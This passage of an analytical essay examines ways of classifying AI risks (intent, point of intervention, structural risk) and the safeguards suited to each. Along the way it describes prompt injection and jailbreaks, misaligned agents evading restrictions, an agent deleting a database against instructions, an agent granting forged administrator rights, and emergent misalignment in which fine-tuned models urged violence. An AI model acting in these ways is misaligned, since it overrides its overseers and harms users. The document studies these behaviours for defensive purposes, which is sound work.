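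The alternative to sorting risks by who intends harm is to start from a particular harm, map the people, organisations and technology that together produce it, and then choose where to act. Who should act at each place depends on who has the expertise, the means, enough independence, and some claim to represent the people at risk. AI developers have the means and much of the technical expertise, but they have a commercial interest in the outcome and don't represent the people at risk.

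Image-based sexual abuse, which means making or sharing intimate images of people without their consent, is a good example. A classification by intent puts most of it under misuse, which says very little about what to do. In 2024 the White House obtained voluntary promises from companies at several different places:

- Model developers promised to keep abusive images out of their training data and to test whether their models would produce them.
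- Payment companies promised to help limit services to businesses that produce or publish the images.
- GitHub, where programmers share code, promised to ban software designed for making them.
- Microsoft promised to try removing copies of images that victims had reported from Bing's search results.

Congress added legal duties in 2025 with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires platforms to remove an image after the victim notifies them.

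Mapping the places to intervene can also show that the wrong party has taken on a job. Model developers promised to clean their training data, but if a company that supplies a dataset cleaned it once, every developer who uses it could have the clean version. The supplier would need to know which images are abusive. StopNCII, a nonprofit that works directly with victims, keeps a database that can help identify those images.

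Intent still matters even here. The 2025 law also makes people liable if they "knowingly" publish such images, though the platform has to remove the image regardless of the publisher's state of mind.

### Cataloguing safeguards

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collects safeguards for AI in general. It takes 831 of them, which it calls mitigations, from 13 frameworks published since 2023 by governments, standards bodies and research organisations, and sorts them into four categories with 23 subcategories.

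| Category | Mitigations | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 | 36% | Releasing a model in stages |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | Protecting whistleblowers |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Reporting incidents |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | Protecting model weights from theft |
| Unclassified | 16 | 2% | Avoiding hype |

The MIT AI Risk Initiative tried five ways of grouping mitigations: by stage of risk management, stage in the AI system's life, who carries out the action, the risk it addresses, and whether it targets technology or human behaviour. Combining the system's life stages with the split between technology and behaviour fitted the largest share of mitigations. An earlier draft, *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), adds that the other groupings could also be useful, so even people who agree to sort by safeguard still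 have to choose between several schemes.

The catalogue doesn't yet connect mitigations to risks. Many are listed without any specified risk, and Saeri and colleagues call a mapping between the two "a critical next step". Until someone makes one, the pharmacy's manager would have to work out herself which of the 831 mitigations might stop a lethal answer. The counts are also a poor guide to importance, since two long government documents, one American and one British, supplied 373 of the mitigations, or 45 percent.

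Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, wanted to know what people actually do after an AI system causes harm. They collected 9,705 news articles from three databases of AI incidents and had a language model, GPT-5-mini, extract every response that an article mentioned. About 6,900 articles mentioned at least one. The model then proposed categories for the responses in batches, and the researchers compared these by hand with the MIT taxonomy. They had to add four categories:

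- Corrective and restrictive actions, such as switching off a feature. Air Canada suspended its chatbot after an incident that cost the airline $482 in refunds.
- Legal, regulatory and enforcement actions, such as lawsuits and fines.
- Financial, economic and market controls, such as compensation or a ban on buying a product.
- Avoidance and denial, where a company rejects responsibility or says that no harm occurred.

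Popchanovska and colleagues also added two subcategories to the old categories, one for investigating incidents and one for training and supporting people. Together with their other additions, these raised the number of subcategories from 23 to 32, or by 39 percent. GPT-5-mini then gave each article up to five labels, 23,994 in all, and 40 percent of these belonged to the new subcategories. They describe this as a 67 percent expansion of the taxonomy, but that figure is the number of labels in the new subcategories divided by the number in the old ones.

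The labels may not be very accurate. Saeri and colleagues tried using language models for the same kind of extraction and found that the models missed some mitigations, merged others and made some up, so people did the work instead. Popchanovska and colleagues checked 300 texts by hand and found that different instructions to the model changed each category's share by only 1 to 3 percent. This shows that the model was consistent, but it could have made the same mistakes every time.

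Still, errors alone are unlikely to explain the gap between the two lists. The frameworks mostly describe what an organisation should do in advance, while an article about an incident describes what happened afterwards. Journalists are also more likely to report a lawsuit than a routine test, and a safeguard that works leaves no incident to report. The incident study fills in much of the bottom row of Haddon's grid, but denial doesn't belong there. It isn't a safeguard because, as Popchanovska and colleagues say, it limits liability rather than directly reducing harm.

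### Limiting what an AI system can reach

The argument about not having to read minds may be strongest when the mind in question belongs to a machine. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) look for ways to prevent people from losing control of advanced AI systems. The intuitive approach is to examine a system's capabilities and its propensities, or what it can do and what it tends to do. They set this aside for now because researchers don't agree on which capabilities would lead to loss of control, what smaller abilities make these up, or how much of each would be dangerous. They focus on three things outside the system:

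- The deployment context is the task together with the setting. A system that transcribes old documents for an army is much less dangerous than one that helps the same army choose targets.
- Affordances are the means a system has of affecting the world, such as internet access or an email account.
- Permissions are what it may do with them. An agent might have access to a social media site with permission to read posts but not to publish any.

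Stix and colleagues advise checking whether each affordance is necessary for the task and keeping permissions to the minimum. They would rule out some deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons. This resembles the strategy of keeping energy away from the people it could hurt, which Haddon described in a 1973 paper that Carol Runyan revisited in a later commentary.

The advice is the same whether the danger comes from misalignment or from what Stix and colleagues call pure malfunction. They mention an AI system that deleted an entire database despite an instruction not to modify the code. It may be hard to settle whether the system misunderstood the instruction or disregarded it, but in either case the database would probably have survived if the system had lacked permission to delete anything.

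Stix and colleagues see two weaknesses in their approach. Restrictions make a system less useful, so companies and governments will be under growing pressure to loosen them. A more advanced system might also persuade people to grant it more permissions, or get around the restrictions in an unforeseen way. Intent matters to this second weakness, because a system that tries to escape its restrictions is an adaptive adversary and may get past restrictions that would contain a malfunction.

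### Objections

A scheme built around safeguards may favour risks that already have them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative admits that classifying mitigations "naturally privileges observable actions" over conditions such as a good safety culture. It also notes in its draft that the 13 frameworks rarely mention aligning models with human goals, which it considers fundamental to preventing catastrophe. Only 9 of the 831 mitigations fell into that subcategory, so someone who used the catalogue as a guide to the risks would conclude that misalignment hardly matters.

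This is a serious problem for lists of existing safeguards but a smaller one for lists of places to intervene. Haddon's grid has nine cells even if no one has thought of anything to put in them, and an empty cell can prompt people to look for a safeguard. The grid helps less when nobody knows of a good measure for any cell. Perhaps no one could have stopped every pharmacy from laying off its pharmacists, for example, and a table with "none" in every row would describe that risk poorly.

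Another objection is that the scheme becomes outdated as safeguards change. Amodei and colleagues could hardly have included a classifier for chatbot answers in 2016, and Popchanovska and colleagues were revising the MIT taxonomy within months of its publication. The places to intervene seem to last longer. Researchers still use Haddon's grid after half a century. *Social Determinants of Health and Injury Among Children* uses it to look for ways to prevent childhood injuries. But AI changes faster than cars, and new places to intervene appear. For example, an agent with access to a company's email account needs rules about which tools it may use, unlike a chatbot that only answers questions.

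The most obvious objection is that one risk belongs in many categories. The poisoner's question to the chatbot fits every row of the table at the start of this section. This helps someone planning a defence, because each row is another chance to stop the poisoner if the others fail, but it makes it harder to count cases or compare one year with the next. The official injury tables avoid double counting by giving each death one mechanism and one intent. They could not assign each death a single point of intervention, because most deaths have several.

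## Accident, misuse and structure: the three-way split and its critics

The split into accident, misuse and structural risks draws on both ways of classifying. Accidents and misuse differ in whether anyone wanted the harm, while the structural category comes from an argument about where to intervene. By 2019 most people who wrote about AI policy divided the risks into misuse and accidents alone. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both labels draw attention to the last step in the causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Policymakers who look only at that step tend to choose measures that act there, such as ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for the culprit. The chain is often much longer, which gives governments more places to intervene.

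Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the railways of 1914. On one well-known interpretation, European armies depended on timetables so tightly interlocked that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which pushed even governments that mainly wanted to defend themselves towards war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. But nobody misused the trains, and they ran as intended, so their effect was neither an accident nor misuse.

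Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore wanted analysts to add a "structural perspective". Social scientists use "structure" for the environment and incentives that people face, as opposed to the choices of particular people. Analysts taking this perspective would ask how AI changes people's incentives and how existing incentives change what people do with AI.

### Nuclear deterrence and the Uber crash

Nuclear deterrence illustrates how AI can create risk by changing structure. Deterrence works only if each state could still retaliate after being attacked. If AI helps one state track another's submarines and mobile missiles, the second state may fear losing them and feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, even if it has no wish to attack anyone. The war that followed might not involve any AI systems, but AI would still have made it more likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this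 is. They also mention milder structural effects, such as monopolies (if AI favours big companies) and the erosion of privacy (if AI makes personal data easier to collect and sell).

The example of how structure affects AI is a fatal crash in early 2018 involving one of Uber's self-driving cars. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

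A better vision system would not have prevented this crash. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think more capable engineers might have helped, but that the pressures on those engineers also had to change. Governments usually change such pressures through regulation and legal liability. Pressures between countries are harder to change because no authority stands above them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the US would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from the weapons' speed.

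### What each perspective would change

Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish the perspectives by their "implicit policy counterfactuals", meaning what someone should have changed, from each perspective, to prevent the harm. The last column of the table applies this to the pharmacy with the chatbot.

| Perspective | What it would change | At the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A malicious person's motives, incentives or access | Close the would-be poisoner's account |
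| Accident | An engineer's patience, competence or caution | Test the chatbot's answers about doses more carefully |
| Structure | The incentives that everyone faces | Require every pharmacy to keep a pharmacist |

The three-way split already classified risks partly by where to intervene. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted the structural perspective to "complement" the other two, so that the same event could be viewed from more than one. They used it to explain the Uber crash, which had commonly been called an accident.

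They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow off. If one hiker stays at home, another will set it off. Similarly, they say, changing one person's behaviour often leaves the level of risk about the same.

The Uber crash may not pass this test, because one engineer who insisted on leaving the brake on could have saved the victim. The example makes more sense if the test is about the general level of risk rather than one crash, since another engineer under the same pressure would probably have made a similar trade-off, on that car or the next one. Shah and colleagues, including Dafoe, use a stricter definition in their 2025 paper on AGI safety. They also exclude any harm that a change to one system's safety controls would have prevented. An emergency brake is a safety control, so the Uber crash, one of the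 two main examples from 2019, would not count as a structural risk under their definition.

### A kind of risk or a kind of cause

Other writers soon treated the perspectives as categories. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a legal paper, cites the 2019 article for a list of "accident, misuse, and structural risks" that organisations need to manage. The talk *How could AI governance go wrong?* uses paper clips to illustrate accident risks, very bad men to illustrate misuse, and nuclear war to illustrate structural risks.

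Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) argue in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that structure is primarily a way of looking at a risk, and that any risk can be looked at this way. If so, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, or how much money should go to "structural risks" rather than accidents. A funder can still ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk, and whether changing them would reduce it more than other measures would.

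They nevertheless found that the perspective brings out two groups of risks, which correspond to the two directions of the 2019 article. The first is "AI risks with structural causes". For example, academic incentives to publish might lead to the spread of a language model that somebody then uses for mass misinformation, which is also misuse. The second is "'non-AI' risks partly caused by AI", such as the nuclear war that involves no AI systems. Both groups overlap with accidents and misuse, but some cases belong to neither. In one, competent and well-meaning people gradually hand over control to AI systems because anyone who refuses can't compete.

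Clarke later came to doubt even this. A commenter complained that the post had described the Uber crash as an accident, when the engineers must have realised that turning off the brake would make the car less safe. Clarke largely agreed, and wrote that talk of structural risk now seemed mostly to add "unnecessary/confusing abstraction". When something goes wrong, the cause may be bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and is often a complicated mixture of all three. One could call a risk structural if it comes mostly from incentives, but it is unclear what "mostly" means.

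Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, takes both sides of the dispute. He introduces structural risks as a distinct category, and later says that it is clearer to treat them as a perspective. He adapts Clarke's two groups and adds a third:

- Antecedent structural causes, where a social pressure comes before the danger from AI. A company releases an unsafe model without proper testing because it is racing a competitor.
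- Antecedent AI system causes, where a capability comes first and changes society. Kilian's examples include the algorithms that choose what people see on social media.
- Deleterious feedback loops, where each makes the other worse. Chinese policy removed the barriers between civilian and military research, which increased American distrust. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips, which led to a black market and faster development of chips in China.

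The third group is a real addition, because it may be impossible to say which side of a race came first. Kilian admits that his classification is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem" for this reason. The second group is harder to defend, because it includes using an AI system to design a biological weapon, which is a very clear case of misuse. If a new capability is enough to make a risk structural, practically every AI risk is structural, and the label no longer helps anyone decide what to do.

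Kilian's account of the underlying forces is more practical. He names trust, power and incentives, and traces each from individuals and companies up to states and the whole world, to find where along the causal chain a policy would work best. A company may skip safety tests under market pressure, and a government may rush AI into its army because it distrusts a rival. Their motives are similar, but different institutions would have to restrain them.

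Clarke and Whittlestone seem to be right that "structural" describes a kind of cause, since a careless engineer and a bad incentive can both contribute to the same crash. A category can still be useful for deciding who should do what. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their plan because a single AI developer can do little about them. Such risks often need new norms or institutions, and each may need its own solution. A company can reasonably use the word this way to explain the limits of its own work, but somebody else then has to address those risks.

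### Krueger's attack

Clarke and Whittlestone criticised how people used the third category, structure. The AI researcher David Krueger objected to treating every risk as either an accident or misuse. His *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023) is about existential risk ("x-risk"), above all human extinction. He argues that "misuse" wrongly suggests a villain, since almost nobody wants to destroy the world, and that "accident" wrongly suggests something unpredictable and absolves developers who should have known better.

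Krueger expects something between the two. He says most people are a bit selfish and will accept some risk to the world in exchange for a large personal benefit, and that companies in a race will cut corners on safety and justify doing so. He compares the result to climate change and thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural in this sense. He therefore asks people to stop using the dichotomy without caveats.

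Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied that the distinction is necessary. If an AGI kills everyone, the people who turned it on either wanted this or didn't. Byrnes wrote that newcomers tend to assume he means the first case when he talks about AI catastrophe, even after he has repeatedly told them he means the second. Krueger accepted that Amodei and colleagues had used the distinction to make this point in 2016, and that it was probably a useful simplification there. But he thought that without mention of structural pressures, people would imagine either a science-fiction robot that becomes conscious and rebels, or a boring technical fault.

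Rob Bensinger argued that the dichotomy draws a natural distinction between bad outcomes that the developers intended and those they didn't, even if the terminology is not ideal. If a would-be dictator builds an AI system and fails to align it (that is, to make it pursue the goals he meant it to have), Bensinger counted the result as an accident, because it doesn't matter what the dictator wanted if he can't achieve it. Krueger asked whether "intended" meant that the developers sought the outcome or only that they could have predicted it. He added that "unintentional" would probably be a better word than "accident" in most cases.

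Bensinger's rule works well for choosing safeguards against the system itself, since a misaligned system is dangerous whatever its owner intended, but less well for choosing safeguards against the dictator. A law or an export control that kept powerful AI away from him would also have prevented the disaster, but nobody would look for such a measure under accidents.

### The word "accident"

Much of the exchange was about whether an accident can be somebody's fault. Byrnes thought it obviously can. If a man drives with his eyes closed on a dare and hits a shop, he has had an accident, and everyone will blame him. The inquiry into the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island had the word "accident" in its official name, and its report assigned plenty of blame. Olivier Coutu countered in the comments that people who work in road safety are moving away from the word because it suggests that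 nobody is to blame for a crash. Byrnes remained unconvinced, but conceded that some readers hear the word this way and said he would try to explain himself more carefully.

Rohin Shah, who later led the Google DeepMind paper, argued that the objection applies better to "structural", which suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. When people talk about a company's product, he wrote, "accident" sounds to him like blame. For example, Boeing's 737 MAX crashes were accidents, and people blame Boeing for them. He granted that "accident" does sound blameless where nobody is releasing a product. Krueger called this a good point and saw a rhetorical case against "structural". But he worried that "accident" would lead people to conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and to overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

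Bensinger's main objection to "accident" was that it sounds minor, like breaking a plate. He also opposed replacing it with "recklessness", which another commenter had suggested, because researchers who don't feel reckless would decide the warning was not about them.

These arguments don't prove much about how most people understand the word, since both sides relied mainly on examples and their own sense of English. But Krueger was right that some writers on AI risk define accidents as blameless. Grey and Segerie define them as unintentional failures that happen although the developers have good intentions and follow reasonable safety practices. The Uber crash was not an accident by that definition. Yet they list inadequate testing as a cause of accidents, though a developer who tests inadequately is hardly following reasonable safety practices. Their textbook therefore has no clear place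 for a careless developer, who is neither malicious nor blameless. Amodei and colleagues' definition avoids this problem because it refers to poor design and doesn't assume that anyone was careful.

### A war in which AI systems do as they are told

Byrnes made the most important concession when he agreed with Krueger that accident and misuse are not a good dichotomy for existential risk from AGI. He gave the example of a war between two countries in which the generals on each side tell their AGI to help them win, even if this means killing people in the other country and some bystanders. Both systems obey, and together they kill everyone. Byrnes would not call this an accident, since neither system did anything that its designers never wanted. He would not necessarily call it misuse either, since neither side had to be a "bad actor" for it to happen.

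Byrnes still defended a narrower distinction, between an AI system that does what its designers specifically intended and one that does what they never wanted. Krueger replied that the war is a problem for this distinction too, because it would be odd to say that the designers intended to wipe out humanity. Byrnes called the distinction "pretty solid" rather than "rock solid", and regarded such cases as exceptions. The scenario that worries him most, in which an AI system seeks power for itself and kills everyone, is clearly one the designers never wanted.

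The generals intended each attack but not the combined result, so classifying the case by intent gives different answers depending on whether one looks at the actions or the outcome. It is easier to say where someone could have intervened, for example with a treaty that keeps such systems out of weapons. The structural perspective also fits, although the case may fail the strictest test, because one government could perhaps have saved everyone by surrendering. But neither government had much reason to surrender, and a leader who tried might soon have lost the job.

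### Later defences and replacements

Shah and colleagues dropped the word "accident" in 2025 and divided what it covered into misalignment and mistakes. The new labels describe the system more precisely, but neither shows whether the developer was careless. Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should make severe harm from them much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. That is plausible if developers do this engineering, but Krueger doubted that they would. Shah and colleagues do recognise the danger of a "race to the bottom" and call for common standards to prevent one.

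The most direct argument for separating misuse from misalignment is that reducing one risk can increase the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, point out that an AI system that reliably does what people want will also do it for people who want something terrible. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although in principle there could be techniques that don't. A planner who put both risks in one category could easily miss this trade-off.

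In a 2024 talk called *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, the researcher Richard Ngo proposed that AI safety researchers drop the distinction between misuse and misalignment. Once AI systems are agents, he argued, someone can misuse one by telling it to do something harmful, and from then on it behaves much as a misaligned system would. Some of the research overlaps too, since looking for a hidden trigger that a saboteur has put into a model is technically similar to looking for the conditions under which a deceptive model would change its behaviour. For policy, Ngo thinks it matters more whether the threat comes from terrorists or a state. Publishing a model's weights might help terrorists build biological weapons, but it might also help everyone else defend against a hostile state that has powerful AI anyway.

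Ngo would replace both terms with "misaligned coalition", meaning a group of people and AI systems that tries to seize power illegitimately, whether or not anyone knows which of them is in charge. The term would help a defender who can see only what the group does. But it still depends on intent, since the coalition has to be trying to seize power, and it leaves out mistakes and most structural risks. Ngo's view and that of Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung can both be right, because a monitor can work against either kind of risk while a training method that helps with one makes the other worse.

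Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, keeps nearly all of these distinctions but drops the separate categories. He describes each risk along seven dimensions and lists safeguards for many of the values they can take. Accident and misuse become the two ends of one dimension, intent. For example, he matches customer identity checks to intentional harm, and analysis of the causes of past failures to unintentional harm. He puts structural risk mainly under "linearity", which separates simple chains of cause and effect from feedback loops and cascades. Another dimension, "polarity", covers harms that cannot be traced to a single agent, which is closer to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant by structural risk.

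This lets a risk be intentional and structural at once, as Clarke and Whittlestone wanted. Still, the dimensions are not equally useful. Chin lists no new safeguards for several values, such as harm by a single agent. Some of his classifications also look doubtful. He marks chemical, biological and nuclear attacks as having "internalized" reach, meaning they mostly affect people directly involved, though a released virus would also kill people who were not involved.

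*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) takes up the structural argument without trying to define a category of risk. Drawing on research into industrial disasters, it criticises the "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when holes in several layers of defence line up by chance. It argues that the holes depend on how an organisation works, so defences belong where the organisation's structure makes them matter most, and that designing out the hazard altogether is better still.

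*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) compares AI companies with the organisations behind three earlier technological disasters, and argues that they may drift towards failure "not through negligence or malice". Krueger, by contrast, used structure to explain why negligence is likely. If the 2026 argument is right, Shah's complaint that "structural" sounds blameless applies fully to it. Three disasters can show that drift happens, but not how often organisations under the same pressures avoid it. The argument also poses a problem for sorting risks by point of intervention, because a company could complete every safety procedure and still drift towards failure. The pharmacy's manager could put a safeguard in every row of her table, and the same pressure to cut costs could weaken them all.

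## Does knowing the intent tell you which safeguard works?

If the intent behind a harm reliably determined which safeguard would prevent it, sorting risks by intent and sorting them by where to intervene would produce much the same groups, and the choice between them would hardly matter. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind provide a good test, because they sorted risks by intent to guide the choice of safeguards and then listed the measures for misuse and misalignment separately.

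### Two lists of measures

Many of the same names appear on both lists, but they often refer to different things.

| Measure | Against a malicious user | Against a misaligned AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Check who users are and what they want the model for | Limit the tools and data the system can use |
| Monitoring | Look for attempts to get dangerous help | Look for dangerous actions by the system |
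| Stress testing | Testers play an outside attacker | Testers make the model itself try to cause harm |
| Adversarial training | Find jailbreaks and train the model to refuse them | Find situations where the model behaves badly and train it to behave well |
| Filtering training data | Remove knowledge that could help someone make a weapon | Remove texts about AI turning against people, which a model might imitate |

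Safeguards against misuse and misalignment differ most in access control. To keep malicious users out, Shah and colleagues suggest borrowing from banks, which check customers' identity documents and compare their names against lists of suspected terrorists. These checks don't help against a misaligned system, because an honest customer can be running one. The developer has to restrict the system itself, for instance by letting a coding agent read the whole internet but write to only a few approved sites. A company that tried to improve "access control" without knowing which threat it faced could easily choose the wrong kind.

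The other measures have more in common. Shah and colleagues say that many techniques for suppressing dangerous knowledge could also suppress a tendency to misbehave that a model learned from its training data. For monitoring, they recommend in both cases that a system that uses few resources screen everything and pass the doubtful cases to one that uses more.

Amplified oversight is only on the misalignment list. It means using AI systems to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. In one version, called debate, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. A lawyer would take a very long time to check a contract of several thousand pages, but could quickly check a few lines that a second model had marked as suspicious. Refusing malicious users rarely requires this help, because people can usually recognise a harmful answer, such as instructions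 for a bomb.

In one of the debate experiments that Shah and colleagues review, training the debaters improved the judge's accuracy by about 4 percent, but several others found no significant benefit. A developer who knows that the AI system is the adversary therefore knows what kind of safeguard to look for, but not whether a good one exists.

The same measure can also appear under different names. Repairing a security hole in software keeps out both criminals and misaligned AI systems, and Shah and colleagues propose it for both risks. Their "societal readiness" measures against misuse include using AI to repair security holes in power companies' software, and their "defensive mitigations" against misalignment include using AI to repair software faster.

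Some differences between the lists have little to do with intent. Shah and colleagues mostly picture a person typing questions when they discuss misuse, and an agent taking actions when they discuss misalignment. A developer who catches a malicious user can end the conversation, but stopping an agent may not be enough. If the agent is steering a car towards a wall, something else has to take the wheel, whether the agent is misaligned or obeying a murderous passenger.

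Their proposals for containing an agent hardly depend on intent. They recommend isolating the system, giving it as few permissions as possible and keeping records of what it does, whether the system is misaligned or an outsider has taken it over through a prompt injection or a jailbreak.

Intent matters much more for mistakes. Mistakes come from a lack of ability or information, so a major part of Shah and colleagues' remedy is to make AI systems more capable. That would help the pharmacy's customer with a headache, but it might also help the poisoner, and it could make a misaligned system more dangerous. They also suggest a "shield", a separate check that an action is safe before the system carries it out. Engineers used one when they let an AI system control the cooling of data centres. A shield can keep the temperature within safe limits whatever the reason for a bad command.

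### Six cases and six safeguards

The grid below covers a wider range of cases. It is the author's illustration and doesn't come from a study, and other people might grade some of the cells differently. "Strong" marks a good first choice, "some" a useful addition, and "little" a measure that would rarely help. Access means control over who can use the model or get its weights, and containment means limits on what the AI system can reach.

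The pharmacy has accidentally allowed the misconfigured agent to delete customer records. The pricing agents work for competing pharmacies, and each has learned, without being told to, that prices stay high if it doesn't undercut the others.

| Case | Who wants the harm | Training | Access | Monitoring | Containment | Agreements between firms | Society's own defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
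| Jailbreak for weapons help | User | Some | Strong | Strong | Little | Some | Strong |
| Prompt injection | Outsider | Some | Little | Some | Strong | Little | Some |
| Misaligned agent | AI system | Some | Little | Strong | Strong | Some | Some |
| Misconfigured agent | Nobody | Some | Little | Strong | Strong | Little | Little |
| Stolen model weights | Thief | Little | Strong | Some | Little | Some | Strong |
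| Colluding pricing agents | Nobody | Some | Little | Some | Some | May backfire | Strong |

Three of the cases involve a malicious person, but no safeguard is strong against all three. Vetting customers helps against a user who wants a weapon, but not against prompt injection, because an attacker without an account can still leave instructions where the agent will read them. Containment limits what injected instructions can do, but it does little to prevent weapons help, because the text of the answer is itself dangerous.

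A thief who has copied the weights can strip out the developer's safeguards, as anyone can with an open-weight model. The safeguards that remain are mostly outside the AI industry. For example, most of the leading companies that make custom DNA screen orders against lists of dangerous pathogens, which works regardless of which model a customer has consulted.

The two cases in which nobody wants the harm have even less in common. The pharmacy can fix the misconfigured agent by taking away its permission to delete records. But each pricing agent may be doing exactly what its owner asked, and a monitor inside one pharmacy would detect nothing unusual. A competition authority that looks at every pharmacy's prices has a better chance of noticing the problem. Agreements between firms might slow a race to cut corners on safety, but here, competitors who meet to discuss their pricing software may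 end up fixing prices themselves.

The intent label alone therefore doesn't rule out most of the options. Four of the six columns contain a "strong", and knowing that a malicious person is involved rules out none of those four. Knowing that nobody wants the harm rules out only access. More detailed labels narrow the choice further, since "a malicious user" suggests access checks and "an outsider who plants instructions" suggests containment. But these labels help largely because they describe the person's position relative to the system, which is much the same information as the point of intervention.

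Intent seems to affect how to build a safeguard more than where to put it. It points to only one safeguard in the table, access, whose two strong entries both involve malicious people. Monitoring is a good first choice whether the harm comes from a user, an AI system or a mistake. The misaligned and the misconfigured agent share the same strong safeguards, although only the misaligned one is hostile. Its safeguards would have to be tougher, because it may look for a way round them.

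### Who gave the order

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a conference paper on the security of AI agents, reach a similar view by asking who had the authority to give an instruction. They object to defences that only check whether an instruction or action looks malicious. One of the researchers went through all 45 attack tasks in two tests of AI agents, AgentDojo and WASP, and thought of a plausible innocent version of each. In one task, an attacker gets the agent to transfer $30,000 in instalments of less than $10,000, but someone making a down payment under a daily transfer limit might ask for the same thing. The exercise shows that the action alone may not reveal an attack, but it doesn't show how often people make such requests for innocent reasons.

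Cases that look alike may need different safeguards. If an outsider hides an order in an email, the agent should ignore it, because an email has no authority to give orders. Checking whether the source has that authority won't stop a user who tells the agent to disregard its developer's rules, because the user is allowed to give orders, just not that one. Other cases look different but need the same safeguard. Checking whether an authorised person approved the agent's goal can catch both an agent that has strayed from its task and one that has formed a goal of its own.

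Intent still matters when someone has to classify what happened. If an agent deletes a company's main database while trying to free up storage space, Siu and colleagues say a single action went too far. If the agent had decided to destroy data, they say its goal had changed. They acknowledge that telling these cases apart requires working out what the agent was trying to do. An operator can prevent the harm without knowing this, though, as with the deleted database that Stix and colleagues mention.

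A single incident can also pass through several categories. In another of their examples, a help desk agent is investigating why a user called Bob can't log in. It finds a forged message that describes Bob as an administrator, and changes its goal to giving him administrator's powers. It then does so and records his new status in its memory, where a later session relies on it. The trouble starts with an outsider's deception, but by the end the agent is doing harm even though nobody is attacking it. A check at any of these steps would have stopped this sequence.

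### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Emergent misalignment is stronger evidence that the categories overlap. It occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples, in this case insecure computer code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated wiping out humanity, all in answer to questions unrelated to programming.

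Most of the model's answers were still acceptable. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), it gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight questions selected by Betley and colleagues, and 6 percent of the time on 48 questions they had registered in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared, so the insecure code cannot have been the whole cause. The model may have learned from the code's apparent purpose.

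Researchers still disagree about why harmful fine-tuning leads to broad misalignment. Some attribute it to the apparent purpose of the data, some to features of the training process, and others think that fine-tuning strengthens a harmful "persona" the model already contains. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports the persona explanation with an experiment on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-14B. The researchers identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that they associated with the persona. Blocking this pattern throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding it to a model without the harmful fine-tuning raised the rate to as much as 45.4 percent. This is good evidence about one model, but other models may work differently.

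The effect also occurs with data other than code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, a larger public model, on risky financial data, which raised the model's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 percent.

Domingues and colleagues wanted to compare such results under the same conditions. They fine-tuned eight public models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the effect, which gave them 104 fine-tuned models. They then tested these on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. For each fine-tuned model, they left out items on the subject of its training, because a model trained to give bad medical advice has not generalised if it merely gives more bad medical advice. They scored the change in each behaviour as

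(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model whose rate of misbehavior rises from 20 percent to 60 percent scores 0.5, because that is half of the possible increase from 20 to 100 percent. For 12 of the datasets, a comparison model was also trained on the same questions with good answers. The comparison models barely changed, so the bad answers caused the increase in misbehavior, not fine-tuning itself.

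Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Ministral also lost 6.67 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence. Qwen's unusual design may have limited the effect of the fine-tuning method, so a different method might produce a worse result.

Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, and other language models graded the answers, so the broad pattern is more convincing than the exact ranking. For example, deception increased in every model, though only by 0.005 in Qwen3.8-27B.

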